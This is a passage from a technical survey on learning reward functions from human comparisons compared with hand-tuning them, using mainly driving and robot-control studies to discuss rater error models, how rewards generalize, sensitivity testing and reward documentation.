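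Adding reasons to 200 comparisons per task raised accuracy from 57% to 73%, while collecting 2,000 comparisons without reasons raised it only to 69%. With 2,000 comparisons and reasons, accuracy reached 91%. Reasons also raised accuracy from 55% to 66% on a new task, placing a puck on a goal, for which the program had been given no comparisons.

A looser version of the method requires only that the stated reason explain more of the preference than everything else does. It scored just 63% on the swapped cubes. Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict version when a few reasons explain most answers and the looser one when reasons vary. This gives designers some basis for choosing between them.

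No people took part in this study either. A program attached a relevant reason to each pair, whereas a passenger might blame a car's speed for discomfort caused by jolts. In the cube example, a designer could instead show raters a large blue cube next to a small red one, but would first have to notice that size and colour always went together.

### Assumptions about human error

The preference model also needs an assumption about how often raters err, which is expressed by the rationality level $\beta$ also used in teacher selection. If the weights can be any size, using a single $\beta$ for all answers has no effect on the ranking, because halving $\beta$ doubles the fitted weights. The choice of $\beta$ matters when something limits the size of the weights, or when one reward has to explain both comparisons and demonstrations.

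In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), the program chose from a fixed set of 1,000 rewards, so it could not freely rescale them. Many earlier studies had left $\beta$ at 1. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks a clip whose true return is 2 lower than the other clip's. With $\beta=1$, the true reward gives that answer a probability of 12%. With $\beta=5$, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake almost rules out the right reward. With $\beta=0.2$, it is 40%, and the program only needs more answers to become confident.

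Designers can also estimate $\beta$ by giving people a known reward and seeing how well their answers match it. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people. Estimating $\beta$ helped when participants gave demonstrations through a deliberately awkward interface, but made little difference for comparisons, where they rarely made mistakes.

People also make systematic mistakes, which a noise level may not capture. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases. In one example, a car has to merge between two others. A driver who plans ahead merges whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to pass the car in front. A program that knows the driver is short-sighted can learn from this how much they value speed, which it couldn't learn from the driver who plans ahead.

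If the program wrongly treats a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate can end up worse than its starting guess. Chan and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 10 in that comparison, so some of the harm may come from overestimating rationality. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted $\beta$ instead, their estimates improved for short-sighted demonstrators but not for over-optimistic ones. Chan and colleagues also found that a program often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. A designer with evidence that raters are short-sighted therefore has a reason to model that bias, even without measuring it exactly.

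### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Reward models for chatbots usually start from a language model already trained on a huge body of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten such reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They compared how the models scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences, and found that the one built on Llama favoured "Freedom" and the one built on Gemma favoured "Love".

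Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank early in training and then levelled off. Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are a narrow test, though the earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers.

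The choice between two base models that do equally well on the developer's tests can therefore be arbitrary. Christian and colleagues studied only language, so their results don't show whether a pretrained vision model would introduce similar biases about driving. If it does, the roughly 100 answers a driver typically gives in these studies may be far too few to correct them.

### Do flexible models remove the choice of features?

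The evidence partly supports the claim that neural networks make hand-coded features unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues' networks learned from an Atari game's screen, and networks had the lowest median regret on all three aircraft tasks. A designer who gives a network a jet's raw position doesn't have to decide in advance that left and right turns are equally good.

The designer still decides what the network can observe, as the distance input in the driving study and the missing food in the feeding task show. Where the answers don't determine the reward, the network's design and any pretraining influence what reward it assigns. A tree also assigns rewards that the answers don't determine, because it gives everything in a leaf the same reward, but an engineer can read its rules and notice that none of them distinguishes between distances below 43.3. To find the same fault in a network,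 someone would have to think of testing it on flights at various distances.

Designers can also compare several model classes before choosing one. They can fit a weighted sum, a tree and a network to the same rater answers, look for pairs of trajectories that the three models rank differently, and ask raters to compare those pairs. The new answers would give designers a reason to prefer one model over another. This method can't reveal a concern that none of the three models can represent.

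## Whether learned control rewards generalize better than hand-tuned ones

Designers want a reward to work beyond the clips that raters judged, because the car will drive on roads that no clip showed and the manufacturer may later train a new controller with the same reward. If learned rewards work better than hand-tuned ones after such changes, designers have a reason to prefer them. That result would also suggest that learned weights depend less on the circumstances in which they were fitted.

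### Four kinds of generalization

A reward can generalize in at least four senses:

- New comparisons: it predicts raters' answers about clips that played no part in fitting it.
- New situations: it produces good driving on another road, in another town or in heavier traffic.
- A new controller: it works as well for a policy that starts from scratch as it did for the first one.
- New people: it suits passengers and road users who had no say in it.

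If a learned reward predicts raters' answers to new comparisons, their judgements follow a pattern and the reward fits it, at least on similar clips. This is a weak test, because causal confusion can make a robot fail even when its reward predicts more than 90% of new comparisons. A reward that also works in a new town, or for a new controller, probably depends on something more stable than the particular streets in the first clips.

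A reward that generalizes well may still reflect one group's taste. Suppose a manufacturer fits one reward to hurried drivers and another to cautious ones. The first might make cars overtake trucks on every motorway in Europe, and the second might make them stay behind. Both rewards would transfer perfectly, so a test on new roads would give no reason to choose between them. Such a test can settle other choices, though. If two gap weights work equally well in one town but one of them causes collisions in the next, the designer has a reason to reject it.

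### Volkswagen's planner

In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) compared learned and expert-tuned weights for the same planning software. At each planning cycle, the software generates about 4,000 candidate paths and scores them with a weighted sum of 12 features, including acceleration, jerk and distance from the lane centre. It then follows the best path that meets its safety constraints. To learn the weights, the researchers recorded human driving in a prototype car and used inverse reinforcement learning to find weights that made paths close to the human one most probable.

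They learned separate weights for straight and curvy stretches of road, and tested them on other stretches of the same kind. When learning started from the expert's weights, the average distance between the chosen path and the human path fell by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curves. When it started from random weights, the distance fell by 73% and 43%, but those reductions are relative to the random weights, not the expert's.

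The comparison favoured the learned rewards, because the expert had tuned a single set of weights for general driving. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a different reward for each type of road. A fairer test would have let the expert tune two sets of weights, or used only one learned set. In a follow-up, *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) write that tuned linear rewards, including the ones they had learned themselves, "do not generalize well over different situations". For example, a car should keep to the lane centre on a straight road but may drift from it in a curve. They then trained a neural network that predicts new weights for each situation. It did about as well as separate linear rewards chosen with advance knowledge of the situation.

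The measure of success also favored the learned rewards, which were trained to match human paths. The expert may have cared more about comfort, and many people don't want a car to drive the way they do. The recordings contained no moving traffic, and the engineers had switched off object detection. The results therefore don't cover following distance or overtaking, where disagreements between people matter most.

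### A second race track

In their Gran Turismo 7 study, Muslimani and colleagues also tested more directly how a learned reward works on a new track. They took 56 laps by the game's built-in drivers on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a fast track with long straights, formed 1,429 pairs from them, and labelled the quicker lap in each pair as better. From these pairs they learned a single weight, on progress along the track, and kept the rest of the reward at its default values. They then used the learned reward to train new controllers on Lago Maggiore, which has more complicated corners and more changes of height.

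| Reward | Progress weight | Lap time at Sarthe (s) | Lap time at Lago Maggiore (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.03 | 136.33 |
| Learned with the Soft-TAC loss | 7.0 | 270.72 | 135.85 |
| Learned with the standard loss | 0.5 | 277.71 | 137.39 |

The agent trained on the reward learned with Soft-TAC, the researchers' own loss, was faster than the agent trained on the default reward on both tracks. Its lead shrank from 5.3 seconds at Sarthe to about half a second at Lago Maggiore (0.4 seconds in the researchers' summary), or from 1.9% of the lap time to under 0.4%. The agent trained on the reward learned with the standard loss was slower than the default agent on both tracks.

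To see why the two losses disagree, suppose the reward gives the slower lap of a pair a lead of $d$. The losses for that pair are

$$L_{\text{standard}}=\log(1+e^{d}),\qquad L_{\text{Soft-TAC}}=1+\tanh(d).$$

The slope of each loss determines how strongly a pair affects the weight. At $d=5$ the slope is 0.99 for the standard loss and 0.0002 for Soft-TAC. Under the standard loss, the few pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong therefore keep lowering the progress weight until their effect balances that of all the pairs it ranks correctly. Under Soft-TAC those few pairs have almost no effect, so the weight keeps rising. This makes Soft-TAC less sensitive to mislabelled pairs, but a few correct answers about near misses could also have little effect if they don't fit the other answers.

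The two learned rewards agreed with the comparisons almost equally often, on about 98.5% of pairs for Soft-TAC and 98.3% for the standard loss. A designer who looked only at these figures would have had little reason to prefer one loss, but when the cars were run, their lap times differed by seven seconds. Good agreement isn't always necessary either. The reward that Muslimani and colleagues learned for timid driving ranked most of the timid comparisons the wrong way round, presumably because the fixed weights on other features favoured bolder drives. Even so, cars trained with it collided about once per race, compared with 4.4 times under the default.

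The lap-time experiment is weak evidence for learning from people. Lap times determined every comparison, so there were no human judgements that could be wrong or idiosyncratic. There was also only one weight to set, so an engineer who wanted faster laps could have tried several larger values. The experiment shows that a weight learned on one track can help on another, but not whether several weights learned from human opinions would do the same.

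### Rewards written by a language model

*REvolve*, the system in which GPT-4 writes the rewards, did use human opinions. Hazra and colleagues ran it in the AirSim driving simulator for seven generations of 16 rewards each. In every generation, ten volunteers each compared 20 pairs of clips, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. They also ticked boxes to say what was good or bad about the driving, and GPT-4 received this feedback when it revised the rewards.

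The hand-tuned reward was a weighted sum of four terms, for staying on the path, keeping to a target speed, leaving room ahead and steering smoothly. Hazra and colleagues tried 17 combinations of weights and kept the one that scored highest on a formula they had written to measure driving quality. They then asked new raters to compare the best controllers from each method and converted the answers into Elo ratings.

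| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| GPT-4 reward, with raters' feedback | 1575 |
| GPT-4 reward, with automatic feedback only | 1529 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 |

A lead of 178 Elo points means people would prefer the driving learned from the first GPT-4 reward to the driving learned from the expert reward about 74% of the time. This is some evidence that the GPT-4 reward generalizes to new people, although the new raters may have resembled the old ones.

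Hazra and colleagues tested the finished rewards by using them to train new controllers in two other simulated environments. In the first, which had a different landscape but similar traffic, the car with the GPT-4 reward lasted an average of 1,146 out of 1,500 steps, compared with 710 for the expert reward. In the second, which had heavier traffic, it lasted 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 71.

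The learned reward did better in both places, but neither car could cope with heavy traffic. This failure is hard to see in the researchers' quality score, which was 0.68 for the GPT-4 reward in heavy traffic and 0.75 for a human driver, even though the human completed all 1,000 steps. The score depends mostly on speed and closeness to the path, so a car can score well for as long as it keeps driving. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the controller's vision system sometimes failed to notice oncoming cars, which no reward could have fixed by itself.

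It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the raters. The version with automatic feedback, which used the researchers' formula in place of human judgements, accounts for 132 of the 178 points. The version with raters gained another 46, but in this rating system a single win between two equally rated cars puts them 32 points apart. GPT-4 also had other advantages over the expert. It produced 112 rewards to the expert's 17 and could change the form of each term, while the expert's search changed only the weights.

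A reward written by a language model such as GPT-4 is hard to classify as learned or hand-tuned, because the model was presumably trained on many rewards that engineers designed by hand. Hazra and colleagues gave the variables unusual names and left the simulator's name out of the prompt so that GPT-4 would not reproduce a memorized reward. But it could still follow common practice, such as adding up terms for speed, smoothness and safety. The prompt also included the same hand-set target speed as the expert's reward, 9 to 10.5 metres per second. If many engineers have copied the same arbitrary choice, GPT-4 may repeat it, and raters will correct it only if they notice its effect in a clip.

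### A retest in another simulator

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used the best reward from *REvolve* to train controllers in a CARLA town with 20 other vehicles and as many pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. GPT-4 and the volunteers had developed that reward in a different simulator, AirSim. The researchers did three training runs for each reward and tested each controller on ten routes in the same CARLA town.

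| Reward | Routes completed | Average speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: penalty for collisions only | 0% | 0.3 |
| Hand-written: progress, arrival and overtaking, with collision penalties | 0% | 7.1 |
| Hand-written: smooth control and a constant bonus | 40% | 6.1 |
| Hand-written: speed and lane-keeping, with collision and steering penalties | 50% | 16.0 |
| *REvolve*, with raters' feedback | 40% | 10.3 |
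| *REvolve*, with automatic feedback only | 40% | 7.8 |

Whether the *REvolve* rewards did better depends on which hand-written reward they are compared with. They easily beat two of the four, tied with a third on routes completed and lost to the fourth by three routes out of 30, though the car trained with that fourth reward hit things at a higher speed. The version of *REvolve* with raters completed no more routes than the one without them. The retest also used a different training algorithm from the original study, and Booth and colleagues found that changing the algorithm can by itself change how hand-tuned rewards rank. The retest therefore doesn't show whether the new town or the new algorithm caused the modest result.

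Huang and colleagues also tested some of the trained cars in four CARLA towns where they had not trained. Cars trained with the smooth-control reward, which a designer wrote by hand, reached their destination on 14.3% of routes. Cars trained with the researchers' new reward, which uses vision-language models to recognize danger, did so on 5.8%, and cars trained with their earlier reward of this kind did so on 6.8%. However, the new reward's cars hit things at an average of 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two groups.

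This test moved trained controllers to new towns without retraining them. A controller may fail in a new town because its training included no roundabouts, even if its reward scores roundabouts correctly. Testing whether a reward transfers requires training a new controller with it in the new place, as Hazra and colleagues did. The two vision-language rewards were also not learned from raters' comparisons, so the result is a warning about automatic rewards in general and provides little evidence about human feedback.

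### Three simple tasks where the default won

Muslimani and colleagues also studied Lunar Lander, where success is easy to check because at least one leg must touch down on the landing pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any scores. The program then learned the eight weights from these judgments. The 11 practitioners who set the weights by hand saw 15 of the pairs. In the table, agreement ranges from −1, when a reward ranks every pair opposite to the expert, to 1, when it ranks every pair the same way.

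| Source of the weights | Agreement with the expert | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Learned, Soft-TAC loss | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% |
| Learned, standard loss | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% |
| Practitioners who saw their agreement score | 0.42 to 0.81 | 63% |
| Practitioners who did not see it | 0.24 to 0.68 | 20% |

Whether the learned weights beat hand-tuned ones depends on which hand-tuned ones they are compared with. The learned weights did much better than those chosen by practitioners who had no agreement score, four of whom produced landers that never reached the pad. But those practitioners had an unusually hard task, because they could not train a controller to see what their weights did, as designers normally can. The simulation's default weights, which were also hand-tuned, worked every time.

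The default reward also won despite matching the expert's choices less than any of the learned ones. One reason may be that the expert judged more than whether the lander reached the pad. When both landers in a pair failed, for example, the expert preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to hovering before an inevitable crash. A reward can match such preferences without helping the lander reach the pad.

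Another possible reason is that comparisons give little information about which rewards are easy to learn from. Four of the eight features measure changes from one moment to the next, such as the change in distance from the pad. As in potential-based shaping, these changes mostly cancel over a flight, so comparing two whole flights gives information mainly about where they ended. During training, however, the controller uses these terms at every step as feedback on whether it is getting closer, slower and more upright. The default reward gives the distance, speed and tilt terms the same weight as a crash. The learned rewards mostly give them much less weight, so they may guide an untrained controller less.

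The defaults won by more in two other tasks. Reacher is a robot arm that must touch a target, and Hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward. Muslimani and colleagues turned ratings from seven people for Reacher and six for Hopper into comparisons, and fitted a neural network to each person's answers. In Reacher, the average return was −23 for the learned rewards and −3.5 for the default. In Hopper, it was about 1,010 for the learned rewards and 2,540 for the default. But these returns were calculated with the default reward, so a controller that raters preferred for a smoother hop would lose points unless the default also rewarded smoothness. These two results show that the learned rewards differ from the defaults, but not that they are worse.

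### Training a new controller with a finished reward

Raters usually correct the reward's mistakes while the controller is training, so the controller's final performance may depend on the two having developed together. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward could train a new controller. They froze the reward, trained the new controller from scratch, and measured its return under the true reward. A program had answered the comparisons used to learn the reward, following the true reward and the Bradley-Terry model, so human inconsistency did not affect the results.

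One experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the first controller trained between rounds of comparisons. Total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new controllers with each reward. Longer training made the first controller run better but made the new controllers worse.

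McKinney and colleagues suggest that when the first controller is trained for longer, it soon runs well, so nearly all the clips used to fit the reward show good running. The reward can then distinguish good running from slightly better running, but not falling over from getting up. It might therefore give little useful guidance to a new controller, which begins by falling over. The researchers did not see the same effect of longer training in a small grid world, so it may not be general.

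The grid world consisted of two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The first controller seldom left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the fitted network sometimes gave a spot there a very high reward by accident. Some of the new controllers went to such spots and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the answers, these accidental rewards became smaller and every new controller did at least as well as the first.

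Averaging five reward networks instead of using one hardly changed how well the first controller did, so a designer who tested only that controller would have had no reason to prefer either option. The choice mattered only when someone reused the reward to train another controller. The same was true of the number of training steps between rounds of questions. Retraining can therefore reveal reasons for choices that would otherwise be arbitrary, and McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers do it more often. Their tasks were simple, but they cite earlier work that found similar failures in Atari games.

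Hand-tuned rewards can also fail when the controller changes, because designers often fit them to one algorithm without meaning to. But a weighted sum of a few features has fewer ways to produce an accidental peak where nobody tested. No study described here made a direct comparison, which would require retraining with several algorithms on both a hand-tuned and a preference-learned driving reward.

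### Who sets the measure of success

Much of this evidence depends on how success was measured. The learned rewards did well when success meant imitating human paths or setting fast lap times, which their training data recorded, and the default rewards in Hopper and Reacher did well when judged by default return. On two more neutral measures, landing on the pad and reaching the destination, the best hand-written reward did at least as well as the rewards that used human judgements. These are only two tests, and one of them is a very simple game.

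*DriveReward*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), is a newer example of the same difficulty. They trained a vision-language model to score a car's planned path from a front camera image, the car's own motion and a navigation instruction. Fixed rules supplied most of the training labels, including those for collisions, progress and staying on the road. A larger model scored legality as 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither. Designers chose the rules and the score of 0.5, and nobody compared clips.

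Reinforcement learning with this reward raised one planner's benchmark score from 89.1 to 90.7 out of 100. Chen and colleagues describe the overall results as comparable to using the rules directly. But the benchmark score comes from the same rules that produced many of the labels, so matching it mostly shows that the model learned to imitate them. The model is useful in practice because it can score recordings for which nobody has measured the exact positions of cars and kerbs. That would let the designers' judgements be used on more roads, but it would not make those judgements better founded.

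Neutral judges would help more than another benchmark. Researchers could give an expert and a learning program the same features and number of training runs, then use each of the two rewards to train new controllers in a town that wasn't used to develop either reward. Passengers and pedestrians who had taken no part in the design could judge the results. The researchers would still have to choose the mix of judges, but neither reward would have an advantage from being fitted to the test.

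### New raters and the same task

Muslimani and colleagues' data also show how much a learned reward can depend on who gave the ratings. In Reacher, the rewards learned with Soft-TAC from seven people led to average returns between −13 and −48. In Hopper, the rewards learned from six people led to more similar returns, between about 930 and 1,140. The task in Reacher is to touch a target, which leaves little room for personal preference, so the spread there probably reflects differences in how consistently people rated more than differences in what they wanted. The fitting method also mattered. One person's ratings led to a return of −53 with the standard loss and −21 with Soft-TAC.

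If a reward for touching a target depends this much on the rater, one for overtaking could depend on the rater even more. In these studies, only the new raters in *REvolve* judged driving trained with a reward that other people had shaped, and they watched a simulated car on a screen. Ratings from pedestrians at the kerb, or from passengers who get carsick, would be a harder test.

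## When moving an arbitrary choice is an improvement

Even if feedback only moves an arbitrary choice, the move is an improvement if the new choice affects the car's behaviour less than the old one did or if outsiders can inspect it more easily. It is also an improvement if the people affected can object to the new choice and have some chance of getting it changed.

### Four choices compared

| Choice | Effect on behaviour | Ease of inspection | Who could object to it |
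|---|---|---|---|
| Gap weight | Large near a value where a ranking flips, otherwise small | Easy to read, hard to translate into driving | Mostly engineers |
| Rater panel | Large where tastes differ, small for collisions | Easy if the developer describes the raters | Anyone who feels left out |
| Question wording | Moved answers by about ten percentage points in a simple game; unknown for driving | Easy, since it is one sentence | Anyone who reads it |
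| Loss function | Seven seconds a lap in Gran Turismo | One line of code, whose effect few people could predict | Specialists |

A cyclist is unlikely to have a view on whether a gap weight should be −0.3 or −0.5, but can easily ask why a panel of raters included no cyclists. This makes the choice of panel easier to contest than the weight, although it may affect the driving just as much. But the panel can be harder to inspect than it looks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state while working distort their answers, and a published list of raters would not show which answers came from people who were tired or bored.

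The criteria can conflict. In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, averaging five reward networks made new controllers less dependent on chance variation in fitting, but it leaves an inspector with five networks to examine instead of one. Clone-robust fitting limits the influence of near-duplicate clips, but it adds a distance measure that few outsiders would be equipped to question. If passengers set their own weights, they can change any setting they dislike, but the driving then depends heavily on their choices, and a cyclist beside the car has no control over those.

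Reducing a choice's effect should usually come first, because nobody needs to inspect or contest a choice that changes nothing. When people want different things, removing the effect may be impossible, and it then matters more that the people it disadvantages can object. Making a choice easy to inspect does little good by itself. Anyone could read CARLA's tiny collision weight in the 2017 paper, but someone had to work out what it implied, as Knox and colleagues did with their indifference-point tests. Readable reward trees make the same analysis possible for a learned reward.

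### Measuring how much each choice matters

A designer can measure the effect of these choices with a sensitivity test:

1. For each choice, list options that the designer could defend, such as three rater panels, three question wordings, three comparison sets and three combinations of model class and loss. Leave out any option that there is good reason to reject.
2. Pick something to measure that road users care about, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead or the distance from a pedestrian at which the car starts braking.
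3. Start from one combination of options, change one choice at a time, and refit the reward after each change.
4. Train a new policy from each reward. Repeat the training with several random seeds, because two runs with the same reward also differ.
5. Drive every policy through the same traffic and record the measurement.
6. Compare the spread that each choice produces with the spread from seeds alone, and with the spread among policies trained on hand-tuned rewards that the designer could defend.

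The table gives invented results for the gap that a car keeps behind a truck at 30 metres per second.

| What changes | Standard deviation of the gap (seconds) | Same, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rater panel | 0.30 | 9 |
| Model class and loss | 0.20 | 6 |
| Question wording | 0.10 | 3 |
| Comparison set | 0.10 | 3 |
| Random seed | 0.03 | 1 |
| Hand-tuned weights, for comparison | 0.40 | 12 |

If the effects simply add up, their variances do too, and the total spread for the learned reward is

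$$\sqrt{0.30^2+0.20^2+0.10^2+0.10^2+0.03^2}\approx 0.39\text{ seconds}.$$

That is almost the same as for hand-tuning, so in this example learning has moved nearly all of the arbitrariness. But suppose the designer then finds a test that favours one model and loss, and a good reason to use one panel, perhaps that a regulator requires a representative sample of road users. The remaining choices give a spread of only 0.14 seconds, or about four metres. The spread shrinks because the designer has found reasons for some of the choices, and an engineer who found evidence for a narrower range of hand-set weights could reduce it by a similar amount. Moving an arbitrary choice helps if it is easier to find reasons for the new choice than for the old one. Survey researchers know a good deal about choosing a panel, but there is no established method for choosing between weights of −0.3 and −0.5.

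The effects may not simply add together, since a wording might matter to one panel and not to another. Checking for this means fitting all 81 combinations of options instead of nine and, with three seeds each, training 243 policies instead of 27. The extra training can take years. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one full-strength racing agent takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. On that equipment, 27 policies would take nine months and 243 would take more than six years, though a simpler simulator would be much faster.

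The result also depends on which options the designer compares. If all three panels of raters are car owners, the choice of panel may appear to hardly matter, so critics should be able to add options of their own.

### How close published studies come

No control study described here has run the whole test. Muslimani and colleagues changed only the loss in their Gran Turismo study. They couldn't vary the raters because the labels came from measurements of the driving. With comparisons favouring aggressive driving, their Soft-TAC loss gave an overtaking weight of 2.7 and the standard loss gave 1.4, and the Soft-TAC cars left the track significantly more often. With comparisons favouring timid driving, the collision penalty was 2.4 under Soft-TAC and 0.8 under the standard loss, but the differences in driving were too small to rule out chance. A threefold difference in a weight therefore doesn't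 guarantee a clear difference in behaviour, so the test has to train policies as well as compare fitted rewards.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) compares single and personalized rewards on a simulated highway. A personalized method did best for a user who liked high speed and for one who liked the rightmost lane. For a third user, who mainly wanted to avoid collisions, the single reward outperformed every personalized one. The researchers suspect that the trajectories in the data were too alike to show what this user wanted. If so, the choice of trajectories to compare affected which kind of reward worked better, and changing only one of these choices at a time would not reveal that effect.

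The closest match to the full test is Ali and colleagues' study of chatbots, which used ratings from 1,095 people and repeated each comparison on seven base models. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered a toxicity score by 0.035. Using a five-point scale lowered it by 0.044 more than using yes-or-no answers, and keeping every rating lowered it by 0.084 more than using only the majority's verdict. One training algorithm beat another by 0.139. How the researchers handled disagreement and which algorithm they used mattered more than whether the raters were men or women, although the public would be much less likely to ask about those choices than about the raters' gender.

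Keeping every rating also left more training data than taking a majority vote, but that probably isn't the main reason it worked better. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one label per item, as a majority vote does. The gender comparison is weak evidence about other ways of choosing raters. For a car, choosing pedestrians instead of passengers as raters could matter far more.

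### Between hand-tuning and learning

Designers can also keep control of the weights and use other people's judgements to check them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the agreement score that some practitioners saw in the later Lunar Lander study. It compares a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's:

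$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A risky drive that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Any crash return below −90 would raise it to 1, so the coefficient can show that −50 is a mistake but not whether −91 or −9,000 is the better value. To narrow the range, the person would have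 to rank drives with a smaller chance of crashing, so the choice of trajectories matters here too.

The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty creature that Booth and colleagues had studied. Participants picked the reward that trained better controllers 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. But the researchers generated the trajectory ranking from the task's own score, not from an expert's judgment, and used the same score to decide which reward was better. The coefficient therefore gave participants unusually good information about the right answer.

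The coefficient also needs enough data. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues needed about 100 comparisons before it predicted an AI judge's preferences among trained agents comfortably better than chance. In the creature's small world, 12 ranked trajectories gave much the same coefficients as 1,200. Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons, so the two results are closer than they look.

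Another method lets the designer tune a separate reward for each situation. Suppose a car drives well on a motorway with any gap weight from −0.1 to −0.5, and in a town with any from −0.4 to −2. A designer working on one place at a time might pick −0.2 for the motorway and −1 for the town, but neither works in both places. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, treat each reward only as evidence that the behaviour it produces is good in that place. Their program then looks for one set of weights under which all the behaviours score well, which here would point to the overlap between −0.4 and −0.5.

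They tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Designing a reward for each environment separately took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one reward for all of them together, and the resulting rewards lost 69.8% less return in new environments. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all the features. Participants were shown the path the robot should take, so the study tested how well people can express a given goal, not what happens when designers disagree about the goal.

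*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for situations in which the current reward is most likely to need revision. The program keeps a collection of rewards that fit the designer's work so far, and proposes the environment where the designer's next revision should narrow that collection most. He and Dragan tested it with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane. The resulting cars broke fewer of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road, than cars whose rewards were designed using random environments or the most crowded ones.

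The revealing cases often looked easier than others. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Such a case can give the designer a reason to prefer one of two weights that had seemed equally good. However, the method can find only cases that the simulator can produce, and the other cars in this simulator always drove at constant speed.

### Fixed limits on what a reward can decide

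A designer can also put some behaviour beyond the reward's reach. The policy then maximizes its expected return subject to a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le d,$$

where $C(\tau)$ measures how much a trajectory breaks a rule and $d$ is the most that the designer will accept. With a strict minimum gap of 1.5 seconds, two rater panels whose rewards would have led to gaps of 1.2 and 1.4 seconds both produce a car that keeps at least 1.5. The limit reduces the effect of the panel, the wording and the loss all at once.

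Someone still has to choose the limit. Ma and colleagues disqualified racing agents that spent too long touching other cars or off the track. To set the two limits, they trained five copies of an existing agent, GT Sophy, and used the worst result on each measure. Training five more copies could have loosened the limits but not tightened them. The limits disqualified none of the ten agents from the full system, two of the ten from a simpler version that also used human feedback, and seven of the ten when a language model gave the feedback instead.

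He and Dragan used their seven rules only to judge the finished cars, and give two reasons for not building them into the reward as hard constraints. A car is sometimes right to break a rule, for example by braking uncomfortably hard when it reaches an accident. The rules also leave out a lot of bad driving, such as tailgating. These are good reasons not to rely on limits alone, but they count less against a limit on something nearly everyone rejects, such as hitting a pedestrian to save time. A public authority can also publish a limit and hear objections to it, which is harder to do with a neural network.

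### Recording the choices

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers would keep updating for as long as a system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the system's aims, the people and institutions it affects, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Developers would have to explain how they scaled the terms of a reward against each other, whether they discarded any data, and how users can contest the system's decisions. They would also compare behaviour under alternative specifications, and the results of a sensitivity test would belong in that comparison. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents the reports as intended for regulators as well as designers, and as something to have ready before a system goes into use.

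One of Gilbert and colleagues' sample reports covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The site once made new users rate 15 films before it would recommend any. This took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of new users never finished, so the site switched to asking about groups of films. The report also records that broad trends in the ratings stayed the same after the site removed a legend explaining what each rating meant, which is some evidence that the legend's wording mattered little. A carmaker could record the same kind of evidence about its questions to raters.

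A report makes choices easier to inspect, but people can contest them only if someone has to respond. Gilbert and colleagues suggest naming events that force a review, such as a request for an audit from stakeholders who have the power to demand one. If no one has that power, a developer can fill in the template without changing anything.

### When participation hides a choice

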